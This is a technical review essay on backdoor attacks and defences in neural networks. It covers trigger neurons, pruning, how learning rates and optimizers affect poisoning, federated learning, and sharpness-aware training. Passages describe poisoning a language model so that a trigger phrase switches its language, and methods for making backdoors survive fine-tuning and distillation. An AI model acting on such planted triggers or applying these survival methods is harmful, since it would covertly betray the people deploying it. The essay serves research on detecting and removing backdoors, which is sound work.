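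However, even an active neuron can respond to a trigger through weights that don't affect the clean loss. For example, a neuron might compute u + 3v, where u is a feature of ordinary objects and v is again the trigger pattern. It fires on every clean image that contains such an object, but if v is always zero on clean images, the clean loss has no slope or curvature along the weight on v. To remove the trigger response, flattening would have to change the neuron's other weights, which the clean task depends on.

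### What happens when the neurons are removed

Pruning gives causal evidence that particular neurons carry the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues pruned channels whose weights were unusually large for their layer, using a cutoff of three standard deviations above the mean, without any data or fine-tuning. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.72 to 2.81 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.67 percentage points.

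Using 500 clean images, Wu and Wang pruned the neurons most sensitive to perturbation and reduced the average ASR across six attacks to 1.15 per cent. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer cut the ASR to 0.43 per cent and left clean accuracy at 99.04 per cent.

These results have not held up consistently. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing ways of finding trigger neurons often agree poorly with TAC. The table gives average ASR on CIFAR-10 after each kind of pruning. The rows average over different sets of attacks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

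| Test | Network | Pruning by weight size (%) | ANP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 2.81 | 18.23 |
| Wu and Wang | ResNet-18 | not tested | 1.15 |
| Lin and colleagues | PreActResNet18 | 78.01 | 36.53 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 29.33 | 49.34 |

Architecture may explain part of the spread. Zheng and colleagues treat each convolution and its batch normalization as a single layer, and Lin and colleagues suspect this limits where the method works. But Iwahana and colleagues also used ResNet-18. In their WaNet network, pruning by weight size cut clean accuracy to 10.23 per cent and left the ASR at 100 per cent, so the pruned network classified nearly every image as the attacker's class.

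Wu and Wang's tests show that neurons other than trigger neurons can also be sensitive. In a test against the Blended attack, they searched for the worst perturbation with ten steps instead of one. ANP then pruned 296 neurons instead of 233, but the ASR after pruning rose from 0.46 to 31.34 per cent. They attribute this to the strong perturbation, which makes many ordinary neurons sensitive too, so that ANP can no longer isolate the ones that matter to the backdoor.

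Lin and colleagues selected the neurons whose weights had changed most during clean unlearning, then reset to zero the 70 per cent of those weights that had changed most. They selected more neurons until the attack success rate (ASR) was almost zero. Across four attacks, clean accuracy fell by about ten points, to between 80.94 and 83.10 per cent. When they reset all the selected neurons' weights, it fell to between 69.53 and 76.41 per cent.

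This result supports the argument for flattening. Clean unlearning moves a weight only if the clean loss has a slope along it, so the clean loss depended on the weights that Lin and colleagues reset. The drop in accuracy is further support, because it means that the backdoor and the clean task shared neurons. Plain fine-tuning afterwards restored clean accuracy to above 90 per cent, but the ASR also rose again, to between 1.69 and 7.6 per cent.

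Iwahana and colleagues removed backdoors by targeting the change in activation directly. They looked for the smallest vector that would make the network assign every clean image to a given class when added to the final layer's input. For the attacker's class, this vector was unusually short and closely resembled the signed TAC of that layer's inputs. They then fine-tuned the network to give the correct label even with the vector added. Average ASR over six attacks fell from 99.71 to 2.43 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 92.24 per cent. The method does not use curvature, so a defender can exploit TAC without finding or flattening sharp directions.

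These interventions show that the chosen neurons, weights or activations matter to the backdoor, but not that the clean loss is sharp along them. BackdoorBench found that the clean loss generally became sharper after ANP. TAC's links to weight norm and to movement during unlearning are still only correlations. A researcher who planted the trigger could test the link to sharpness directly by computing the clean loss's curvature along each neuron's weights, comparing it with TAC, and repeating the comparison in a benign network.

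### Backdoors without distinct trigger neurons

The idea of a small group of trigger neurons fits some backdoors better than others. Most of the experiments above poisoned 5 or 10 per cent of the training data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that the features of clean and triggered images can overlap at lower poisoning rates.

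Common attacks tend to leave a few neurons with far higher TAC than the rest. But Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that an attacker who controls training can spread the backdoor across the network instead. Ranking neurons one at a time could miss a spread-out backdoor, but the backdoor might still lie in sharp directions of the clean loss, because one direction in weight space can involve thousands of neurons.

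## How learning rate and optimizer affect the learning of a trigger

Triggered examples are rare in a poisoned training set, and the clean batches between them can undo part of what the network has learned about the trigger. A larger learning rate speeds up both the learning and the forgetting, so its overall effect depends on how long training lasts and whether the clean and poisoned updates use the same rate.

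### One poisoned example in a hundred

Let v be the strength of a network's response to the trigger, from 0 for no response to 1 for a perfect fit to the poisoned examples. Suppose that each poisoned example closes a fraction η of the remaining gap to 1. Each clean example shrinks v by a fraction of only 0.01η, because clean images barely resemble the trigger. If every hundredth example is poisoned, the two learning rates compare as follows:

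| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which v settles | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Poisoned examples needed to reach half that level | 35 | 4 |
| Clean examples that halve v once the poison stops | about 6,900 | about 690 |

The response settles at nearly the same level in both cases because η multiplies both the push and the pull. The rate mainly determines how soon v settles. A low rate can therefore keep a network from learning the trigger in a short run, or when there are only a few dozen poisoned examples, but it makes little difference in a long run.

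A poisoned example's influence on a training update also depends on how well the network already fits the rest of the data. The slope of the loss on an example is about 1 − p in size, where p is the probability the network assigns to the example's label. In a batch of 100 with 99 clean images at p = 0.99, the slopes for the clean images add up to at most 0.99. If the remaining image contains the trigger and the network has not yet learned it, its slope is almost 1, so it can influence the update as much as all the clean images together.

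The learning rate η also determines which solutions are stable, because λmax must stay below 2/η. A solution where the training loss has a curvature of 100 in the direction that the trigger uses is stable at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200, but not at η = 0.1, where it is 20. A high rate could therefore rule out some ways of storing a trigger. It is less likely to help against triggers such as LF, for which BackdoorBench found that the triggered loss was flatter than the clean loss. A rate high enough to destabilize such a backdoor would probably destabilize the clean task first.

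### Counting poisoned examples in language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues varied the learning rate while counting how many poisoned examples a language model needs to learn a backdoor. One of their backdoors makes Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned text. With the same low learning rate for all three, the attack success rate was high after four batches.

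They then repeated the test with the learning rate that Pythia's original schedule had reached at each point, which is larger for the earlier copies. Roughly the same number of poisoned batches was enough, though the results were noisier for the earliest copy, which had the largest learning rate.

This result seems to conflict with the calculation above, but the test could only have detected a large effect. Each batch held 1,024 poisoned examples, and no clean batches came in between to undo their effect. The number of updates may also matter more than the number of examples. In a related experiment that mixed clean and poisoned text, the model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

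The learning rate mattered much more when they fine-tuned models on a few poisoned examples scattered among clean ones. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, one pair per update, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets users set a multiplier on the learning rate. At a multiplier of 1, the model needed 90 poisoned pairs to exceed an ASR of 80 per cent, but at 16 it needed only 20. The sixteenfold increase in the rate cut the number of poisoned pairs needed by a factor of 4.5, a weaker effect than the simple calculation predicts. The shortfall is hard to explain because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning method.

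The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. At a constant rate, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning was mostly ineffective because later clean training erased its effect, while 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well. When the rate fell linearly during the run, poison at the end was much less effective because the final steps were tiny. Poison spread evenly through the data was about as effective with either schedule.

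### Equal learning rates, unequal steps

An attacker who controls the training run can install a backdoor with a very small learning rate. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) train a benign image classifier, then fine-tune it on partly poisoned data at about one hundredth of the original learning rate, with the last layer frozen. Their trigger is a faint pattern that made the benign CIFAR-10 network choose the attacker's class for only 4.89 per cent of images. Fine-tuning raised the ASR to 99.97 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 90.63 to 87.97 per cent.

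Wang and Zhao want the backdoor to survive distillation, in which a victim trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the backdoored one. They argue that a large learning rate would make the backdoored network overfit to the trigger pattern, whereas a small one makes it build the trigger into features that the clean task also uses. With the simplest form of distillation, three students reached attack success rates of 93.07 to 99.21 per cent. The students trained only on clean images, so the backdoored network's outputs on those images must have carried some trace of the backdoor. This result fits their explanation, although the frozen layer and the choice of trigger may also have helped the backdoor survive.

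Training at "one hundredth of the original rate" means taking much smaller steps only if the optimizer stays the same. Suppose a weight responds only to the trigger, which appears in every hundredth batch, so the weight's gradient is zero in the other 99. The table shows how far one appearance of the trigger eventually moves the weight, with Adam at its usual settings.

| Gradient when the trigger appears | SGD | SGD, momentum 0.9 | Adam |
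|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η | 10η | 10η |
| 0.001 | 0.001η | 0.01η | 10η |

Adam divides the gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. That average is about a hundredth of the square of the gradient that the trigger produces, so its square root is about a tenth of that gradient, and the weight moves a total of about 10η whatever the gradient's size. At the same nominal learning rate, Adam moves the weight as far as SGD with momentum does in the first row, and a thousand times as far in the second.

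Adam also takes larger steps when the trigger is rarer. If the trigger appeared in every fourth batch, one appearance would move the weight by only 2η. The larger steps for rare triggers could help a network learn from very few poisoned examples, but this advantage shrinks if clean images also produce gradients on the weight, because those gradients enlarge Adam's denominator. An experiment that runs SGD and Adam at the same η therefore compares different step lengths as well as different optimizers. A fairer experiment would tune each optimizer's learning rate until both reach the same clean loss, and report how far the weights moved.

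### Searching for settings that resist poison

Engineers usually tune the learning rate, optimizer and other settings for accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, add resistance to backdoors as a second objective. To measure resistance, they train the same network at increasing poisoning rates and plot the ASR. The resistance point is the poisoning rate at which the curve stops steepening and begins to level off. In practice, they use the rate at which the ASR is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

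The defender does not know which trigger an attacker will use, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov test with a random pattern that covers 5 per cent of the input. They chose it to be easier to learn than any realistic trigger, so its resistance point should be a lower bound for realistic triggers. An attacker would gain little from a larger pattern, because adversarial patches covering 2 to 10 per cent of an image can fool a network without poisoning. For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for ten passes, the resistance point was three images, or 0.006 per cent of the training set.

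The search starts with 99 networks tuned for accuracy alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure the resistance point of the best settings, poison the data at twice that rate and train 360 more networks with other settings. They look for high clean accuracy and a low ASR on the test pattern. The best candidates form a frontier along which one objective can improve only if the other gets worse. Search tools that accept a single objective can instead maximize

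α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × ASR

An engineer willing to lose 3 points of accuracy to remove 100 points of ASR would set α to 100/103, or about 0.97.

On CIFAR-10, the search raised the resistance point from 3 images to 16, while clean accuracy fell from 89.3 to 86.5 per cent. Across five image and text datasets, the resistance point rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The chosen settings also raised the resistance points of four more realistic CIFAR-10 backdoors by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. For a single-pixel trigger, the resistance point rose from 0.194 to 0.588 per cent of the training set.

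Greater resistance was expensive. Raising the resistance point 9.3-fold cost 14.8 points of accuracy, and raising it 104-fold cost 42.4 points.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also estimated how much of the variation between the CIFAR-10 networks each setting explained:

| Setting | Share for clean accuracy | Share for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer (SGD, Adam or Adadelta) | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Random label noise | 0.10 | 0.06 |
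| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Batch size | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Momentum | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gradient noise | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 0.01 | 0.01 |

No single setting explains most of the variation in resistance. The shares in the last column add up to only 0.37, so much of the variation probably comes from combinations of settings. The combination of learning rate and optimizer is an obvious candidate, because the search drew rates from the same range, 0.00001 to 2, for all three optimizers, and a rate of 0.1 is ordinary for SGD but very large for Adam. The small share for learning rate therefore doesn't rule out a large effect when the optimizer is fixed. The search also doesn't show how much of the gain in resistance came from the learning rate, because the resistant networks differ from the original ones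 in several settings.

Settings that resist poisoning can also lower accuracy on rare but legitimate examples, because a network that ignores small groups of unusual examples learns less about small classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90 per cent of the cat images from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats.

### Limiting the pull of each example

DP-SGD, a training method developed to protect the privacy of individual training examples, limits the strong pull of a rare example more directly. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the total. In the batch of 100 above, the clean images have slopes of 0.01 and the triggered image has a slope of almost 1. If gradient lengths are in the same proportion, a limit of 0.1 leaves the clean images' gradients unchanged and cuts the triggered image's gradient to about a tenth, so it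 pulls as hard as ten clean images instead of nearly a hundred.

In 2020, Hong and colleagues studied this approach as a defence against poisoning, calling it gradient shaping. It has the same drawback as the resistant settings, because an unusual but correctly labelled image can also have a large gradient. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that DP-SGD is known to affect underrepresented groups disproportionately.

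Clipping each example's gradient separately also slows training and needs special software, so in their own search they clipped the gradient of the whole batch. Batch clipping shrinks the clean and poisoned parts of that gradient by the same factor, so the triggered image has as much influence within its batch as before. The small share for gradient clipping in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well DP-SGD would work.

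### When attacker and victim use different rates

Clean and poisoned examples share one learning rate in ordinary data poisoning, but they can have different ones in federated learning. A server sends a network to many clients, each client trains a copy on its own data, and the server averages the resulting changes. An attacker who controls some clients can choose their learning rate, while honest clients use the rate the server announces.

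Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, analyse this as a contest between two groups. If a share α of the clients is malicious, each round changes the weights by

−(1 − α)η_b g_b − αη_m g_m

where η_b and g_b are the learning rate and gradient of the honest clients, and η_m and g_m are those of the malicious ones. If the gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions, the attacker prevails when αη_m is greater than (1 − α)η_b. With 10 per cent of clients malicious, the attacker's rate must be more than nine times the honest rate.

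Raising the honest rate therefore weakens an attacker who keeps η_m fixed. But the attacker knows the honest rate and can raise η_m in proportion, which cancels the effect. A higher honest rate helps against such an attacker only if something else limits the attack.

Lachnit and Karame simulated the competition between honest and malicious training with a very small network on a two-input classification task. Even when the ratio of the malicious learning rate η_m to the honest rate η_b was fixed, a higher honest rate led to a higher loss on the backdoor task. Each further increase in the ratio helped the attacker less. They attribute this partly to large learning rates acting as a regularizer, which favours simpler solutions.

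Training stability may also limit the ratio of the malicious learning rate to the honest one. If malicious training diverges above a rate of 1, for example, the attacker can use up to 20 times an honest rate of 0.05 but only twice an honest rate of 0.5. The later experiments partly fit this explanation. As the honest rate rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the attacker's best ratio fell from 10 to 0.5 for the Chameleon attack and from 5 to 1 for DarkFed, but for A3FL it was 2 at both honest rates.

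### Changing only the learning rates

Those experiments trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round. The attack began after 1,000 rounds and lasted for 200, and 4,000 rounds of clean training followed. The honest clients' learning rates shrank by 0.1 per cent per round, so a rate that started at 0.1 was about 0.037 when the attack began.

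The table shows the results when Lachnit and Karame raised the honest rate from 0.05 to 0.5 and kept the other settings fixed. They averaged the ASR over the attack rounds and took the highest average across the malicious rates they tested. A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack until the ASR falls below 50 per cent for good.

| Attack | How it works | Fall in highest ASR (points) | Fall in longest lifespan (%) |
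|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Relabels triggered images | 13.15 | up to 79.8 |
| A3FL | Adjusts the trigger to resist unlearning | 4.32 | 87.26 |
| Chameleon | Makes triggered images resemble the target class inside the network | 51.79 | 100 |
| DarkFed | Uses synthetic data | 41.34 | 97.26 |
| FCBA | Splits the trigger among clients | 32.33 | 100 |

This is the study's most direct evidence that the learning rate matters. Higher learning rates for honest clients greatly shortened the backdoor's lifespan in all five attacks, but A3FL still reached almost as high an attack success rate (ASR) during the attack as it did at lower rates. The higher rates thus did more to help the network forget triggers than to keep it from learning them.

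The highest learning rates improve resistance to the backdoor but reduce clean accuracy. A rate of 0.2 for honest clients improved resistance while keeping clean accuracy about the same as at 0.05. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, raising the rate to 0.5 cut FCBA's highest ASR by 19.5 points but also reduced clean accuracy by up to 20.8 points.

A sixth attack, IBA, was an exception because at every honest learning rate, some malicious learning rate kept its ASR above 50 per cent for all 4,000 rounds. IBA generates a separate trigger for each image, and Lachnit and Karame believe these triggers can fool even a network without a backdoor. If so, further clean training would not remove that ability.

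### How published attacks set the honest rate

Lachnit and Karame also audited 15 papers that introduced federated backdoor attacks on classifiers. They chose these from 182 papers at leading conferences between 2019 and 2024 for having a suitable attack and public code. Most of the 15 trained honest clients with a momentum of 0.9 and two passes over the local data per round. Honest clients' learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 when constant, and several papers used schedules instead. Malicious clients' settings varied more, with 1 to 15 local passes. Differences in reported attack strength can therefore come from the training settings as well as from the attacks.

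In A3FL's original schedule, the honest clients' learning rate drops abruptly to 0.002 when the attack begins, so they correct the backdoor only slowly. Lachnit and Karame replaced this schedule with a constant honest rate of 0.02 and left everything else unchanged. Average ASR after the attack fell by about 42 per cent and the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7 per cent. The test favours the defender because the attacker's rate stayed at 0.002, which equalled the honest rate under the original schedule but was only a tenth of the new one.

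### Tuning several settings together

The largest improvement came from changing several settings at once. Lachnit and Karame recommend that honest clients use an initial learning rate of 0.15, ten local passes and batches of 32, with common values for weight decay and momentum. They let the attacker tune its own settings in response. Against A3FL with no other defence, the recommended settings cut the backdoor's lifespan by 98.6 per cent, from 1,000 rounds to 14, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. The true reduction in lifespan may be larger, because the original backdoor was still active when the runs ended, 1,000 rounds after the attack.

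The ASR during the attack fell much less. The results section gives a drop of 10.3 points against the strongest attacker, while the introduction gives a maximum drop of 20.9 points.

This comparison cannot show how much the learning rate contributed, because honest clients also make ten times as many updates per round, with five times as many passes and batches half the size. By round 1,000, the recommended learning rate has shrunk to about 0.055, which is still 28 times A3FL's 0.002. The honest clients' total learning rate per round is therefore about 280 times as high as in the original experiment.

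In a regression on the results of the single-setting sweeps, higher learning rates and more local passes were associated about equally strongly with a lower ASR during the attack. Smaller batches and more weight decay mainly shortened the backdoor's lifespan. Momentum had no statistically significant effect, although *Mithridates* found that it contributed most to resistance. The honest clients' settings together explained less than a fifth of the variation in any outcome, but the regression left out the type of attack and the malicious clients' settings, which also varied.

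## Seeking flat minima while the trigger is being learned

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can weaken a backdoor when defenders use it to fine-tune a network on clean images, but training with SAM on poisoned images often makes the backdoor stronger.

These results are consistent because SAM favours flat minima of whatever loss it is applied to. A defender's loss covers only clean images, so it doesn't penalize the network for losing its response to the trigger. The victim's training loss also covers the poisoned images, so SAM favours weights that still fit those images when the weights are perturbed.

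### Why a robust fit means a stronger trigger

Let m be the margin by which a two-class network scores the attacker's class above the true class on a triggered image. The usual classification loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose SAM's climb lowers the margin by 1.

| Margin | Loss at the current weights | Loss after the climb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

Raising the margin from 2 to 5 lowers the ordinary loss by 0.12 and SAM's loss by 0.30. SAM therefore puts more pressure on the network to respond strongly to the trigger, even after the attack already works. (The example assumes that the climb costs both networks the same margin. A network that reaches a margin of 5 by using larger weights might lose more.)

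Other ways of encouraging flatness can have the opposite effect. For example, the flatness penalty in the Fisher-information paper made the BadNets trigger harder to learn. The loss on triggered images is as flat without a backdoor as with a working one, so under a strong penalty, training may reach a lower total loss, penalty included, by leaving some poisoned images unlearned. This is less likely with SAM, because an unlearned image still has a high loss after its ascent step.

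### Trigger neurons under SAM

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, trained image classifiers on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with and without SAM and compared the neurons' trigger-activated change (TAC). SAM clearly raised TAC in neurons where it was already high, and could lower it in the others. The high-TAC neurons in the last convolutional layer also had larger weights.

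Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons separately in each network, so the neuron with the highest TAC under SAM may not be the same one as under ordinary training. Their comparison shows that SAM concentrated the trigger's effect in fewer neurons, but not how any particular neuron changed. They note that FT-SAM, the fine-tuning defence of Zhu and colleagues, instead shrinks the weights of high-TAC neurons, and they attribute this difference to the poisoned images in their own training data.

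They also prove a proposition about a single update on a poisoned image in a two-class network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A SAM update raises a neuron's weighted input on that image by more than an SGD update does if the neuron is active on the image and its outgoing weight pushes hard enough towards the attacker's class.

The condition arises because SAM's climb changes the update in two ways. It makes the network less confident in the attacker's label, so the loss becomes steeper and the update larger. But it also weakens the neuron's outgoing weight, which makes the update smaller. For a small climb, the update grows overall if

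|a| > h / (pG²)

where a is the outgoing weight, h is the neuron's output, p is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's label, and G is the length of the gradient of the network's output.

Consider a network with one neuron, an input of length 1 and h = 1. If |a| = 1, then p is 0.73 and G² is 2, so the threshold is 0.68 and SAM strengthens the neuron's response more than SGD would. If |a| = 0.5, the threshold is 1.29 and SAM strengthens the response less than SGD would.

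A small p raises the threshold, so few neurons meet the condition before the network has started to learn the trigger. The proposition can explain how SAM reinforces a backdoor that partly works, but not how SAM starts one. Zhang and colleagues identify the neurons that meet the condition as backdoor neurons, but an ordinary neuron that supports the attacker's class and happens to fire on the poisoned image could meet it too.

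### Using SAM to find poisoned images

A defender can use this effect. The defender trains a network on a suspicious dataset, looks for images whose internal features differ from those of the other images, removes them and trains a new network on the rest. This kind of detection often fails when the backdoor is weak.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's strength by the average TAC of its two highest-ranking neurons, and detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Across several attacks and detectors, the correlation between the two was 0.71, so backdoor strength accounted for about half of the variation in detection. But they varied strength by changing the poisoning rate between 0.5 and 5 per cent, and a higher rate also gives a detector more poisoned images to group together, so the correlation alone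 can't separate these two effects.

Training with SAM is a better test because it strengthens the backdoor without changing the data. SAM also spreads out the features of clean images within each class, so Zhang and colleagues rescale the features before running a detector. They tested five detectors against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. The true-positive rate, the share of poisoned images that a detector finds, rose by 34.38 percentage points on average.

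| Detector | Change in true-positive rate (points) | Change in false-positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | +85.5 | −2.3 |
| Spectre | +29.8 | −1.8 |
| Activation clustering | +29.2 | +4.0 |
| Spectral signatures | +24.2 | −1.3 |
| SCAn | +3.2 | 0.0 |

Beatrix accounts for much of the average gain because it found very few poisoned images without SAM. The other four detectors gained 21.6 points on average.

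The rescaling accounts for some of the improvement, but SAM appears to matter more. Against the Blended attack, spectral signatures found 32.9 per cent of the poisoned images with neither change, 60.4 per cent with rescaling alone, 90.6 per cent with SAM alone and 94.6 per cent with both.

A higher true-positive rate does not always justify the extra false positives. For BadNets, activation clustering found 96.8 per cent of the poisoned images without SAM and rescaling. Adding them raised its false-positive rate from 0.1 to 13.3 per cent. In a training set of 50,000 images, it would then flag about 6,300 clean images along with 2,385 poisoned ones.

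The method also works less well when very little of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the average true-positive rate stayed below 60 per cent even with SAM. The average ASR was only 31.8 per cent, so there was often no complete backdoor to strengthen.

### Backdoors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a small share of the agent's recorded experience. For example, the agent could learn to fire a simulated lander's main engine whenever a sensor gives a certain reading.

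Long training can leave an agent less able to learn new things, and engineers use "plasticity interventions" to prevent this. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how seven of them affect backdoors: SAM, weight clipping, weight decay, spectral normalization, layer normalization, Shrink & Perturb (which shrinks the weights and adds noise) and ReDo (which resets inactive neurons).

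The main experiment covered 47 backdoor tasks in nine environments, with four attacks and three random seeds. The attacker planted the backdoor either while the agent was learning from scratch or after it had finished training. Including a baseline with no intervention, this came to 9,024 cases. Ma and colleagues then ran 5,640 more to test combinations of interventions, for a total of 14,664.

They conclude that SAM made the backdoor threat worse, while the other six interventions reduced it to varying degrees. The table gives the average ASR without any intervention and with SAM.

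| Type of task | Learned from scratch (%) | Added after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 69.8 → 69.7 | 73.6 → 68.4 |
| Physics control | 60.8 → 57.9 | 23.4 → 29.5 |
| Robotic | 59.5 → 60.2 | 17.8 → 32.6 |

SAM made little difference when the agent learned the backdoor from scratch. When the attacker added the backdoor later, SAM nearly doubled the ASR in robotic tasks but lowered it in classic control. The other interventions did not always help either; in physics control, for instance, weight clipping raised the ASR from 23.4 to 27.6 per cent. The claim that only SAM worsened the threat is therefore true overall, but not for every type of task.

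About three quarters of the average ASR increase on robotic tasks came from a single attack, TrojDRL, whose ASR rose from 34.4 to 77.8 per cent. The ASR of another attack, SleeperNets, fell slightly. The agents also became better at their ordinary tasks, with average performance rising from 0.745 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is the target. SAM may simply have made it easier to train an agent that had already settled, and the trigger was one of the things it learned.

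A smaller follow-up, using two games with several agents and two other learning algorithms, supports the distinction between the two phases. When the attacker added the backdoor after training, SAM raised the ASR by 6 to 20 points in all four comparisons. When the agents learned from scratch, SAM changed the ASR by no more than 3 points.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to competition for weights. An agent trained from scratch learns its ordinary behaviour and its backdoor together, and training keeps reshaping both. In an already trained agent, the backdoor has to take over weights that the ordinary task uses. They argue that SAM helps the backdoor quickly reach a flat region, where later updates for the ordinary task damage it less.

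Some combinations that included SAM had a larger effect than SAM alone. In robotic tasks, SAM with weight clipping and spectral normalization brought the ASR to 41.8 per cent. In physics control, the ASR with the same combination was 23.7 per cent, almost exactly the baseline.

### Sharpness that swings

Ma and colleagues also tracked λmax during training. Backdoor attacks increased the gap between its highest and lowest values by 635 per cent, and the same gap for weight sizes by 99 per cent.

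This is weaker support for sharp minima than it may seem, because it concerns how much sharpness varied, not how sharp the final agent was. Some of the recorded values were also negative, and in one task they ranged from about −25,800 to 36,400. A loss cannot curve downwards at a minimum, so at least some of these measurements must come from agents that were not at a minimum.

SAM cut the sharpness associated with the attacks to an average of about 2 per cent of its former level, yet the backdoors in robotic tasks became stronger. If these backdoors had worked because of sharpness, removing nearly all of it should have weakened them.

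### How SAM could amplify a trigger's gradient

To explain why SAM strengthens a backdoor, Ma and colleagues calculate how much one triggered example influences an update. Let g be the gradient of the whole batch, r the part of it that comes from ordinary examples, and λ_b the curvature along the direction in which triggered examples pull the weights. Compared with an ordinary update, SAM multiplies the example's influence along that direction by

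1 + ρλ_b‖r‖² / ‖g‖³

where ρ is the length of SAM's climb. With ρ = 0.05, ‖g‖ = 1 and ‖r‖ = 0.8, the factor is 1.64 if λ_b is 20, but only 1.03 if λ_b is 1. SAM thus gives triggered examples the largest boost when the backdoor direction is sharp, and that boost can carry the weights through to a flatter region sooner.

The proof relies on the strong simplifications that all triggered examples have gradients in exactly the same direction, that this direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian, and that curvature does not mix it with the gradient from ordinary examples. The formula also predicts the same boost for any rare group of examples that share a sharp direction, including legitimate ones.

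The formula also applies to both new and already trained agents, so it cannot explain why SAM had almost no effect on backdoors learned from scratch. The explanation for that result depends on competition for weights, which the theorem does not include.

### Backdoors placed in flat regions

An attacker who controls training can deliberately look for flat regions. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, split training into two stages. The network first learns the backdoor with SAM, then continues training on clean data in a way that preserves the trigger. The second stage simulates the fine-tuning a defender might try later.

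To see what fine-tuning does to such a network, Pham and colleagues examined the straight line between the backdoored weights w_B and the fine-tuned weights w_F:

w(t) = (1 − t)w_B + tw_F

At t = 0 the network is the one the attacker released, and at t = 1 it is the one the defender ends up with. For an ordinary BadNets backdoor, clean accuracy and clean loss barely changed along the line, while the triggered loss rose steadily and the ASR fell almost to zero. Fine-tuning could therefore remove the backdoor with little effect on clean performance. For a backdoor from sequential learning, the triggered loss stayed low and the ASR stayed high along the whole line.

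The ASR could stay high because the region where the trigger works is wide, or because fine-tuning hardly moved the weights. Pham and colleagues found that the sequentially trained networks had much smaller gradients early in fine-tuning, so smaller weight changes probably explain part of the result.

An experiment that switched SAM and the second stage on and off helps separate the two explanations. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

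| How the attacker trained | Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.005 (%) | Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.01 (%) | FT-SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.08 | 1.79 | 2.50 |
| Ordinary training with SAM | 28.60 | 3.14 | 99.99 |
| Two stages without SAM | 96.31 | 40.52 | 6.13 |
| Two stages with SAM | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SAM alone did very little to protect the backdoor against plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. The second stage alone partly protected it, and the two together kept it fully intact. Flatness therefore seems to help a backdoor survive plain fine-tuning mainly when the clean updates are already small.

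The results in the FT-SAM column are harder to explain. At a learning rate of 0.005, FT-SAM left the backdoor from ordinary SAM training almost intact, although plain fine-tuning at the same rate removed most of it. Pham and colleagues suggest that FT-SAM works by shrinking the large weights that ordinary optimizers give to trigger neurons. If so, SAM training should leave those neurons with smaller weights, but Zhang and colleagues found that it made the weights larger.

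The results were less extreme on ImageNet-10, a dataset of larger photographs. After plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, BadNets backdoors from several versions of the two-stage method had an ASR of between 70.43 and 87.95 per cent. An ordinary backdoor's ASR fell to 10.47 per cent, but the model's clean accuracy also fell, from 89.65 to 51.38 per cent. These tests don't show whether the backdoors would survive a higher learning rate, because 0.01 was the highest used for plain fine-tuning.

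### Flatness or distance?

Pham and colleagues explain the backdoor's survival by noting that the loss rises by at most about ½λmax·d² when the weights move a distance d from a minimum. They argue that SAM keeps λmax small and that the clean second stage keeps d small. The limit is more sensitive to d, because halving d cuts it to a quarter, while halving λmax only cuts it in half. They infer that λmax is low from their use of SAM, so the argument doesn't establish how flat the networks were.

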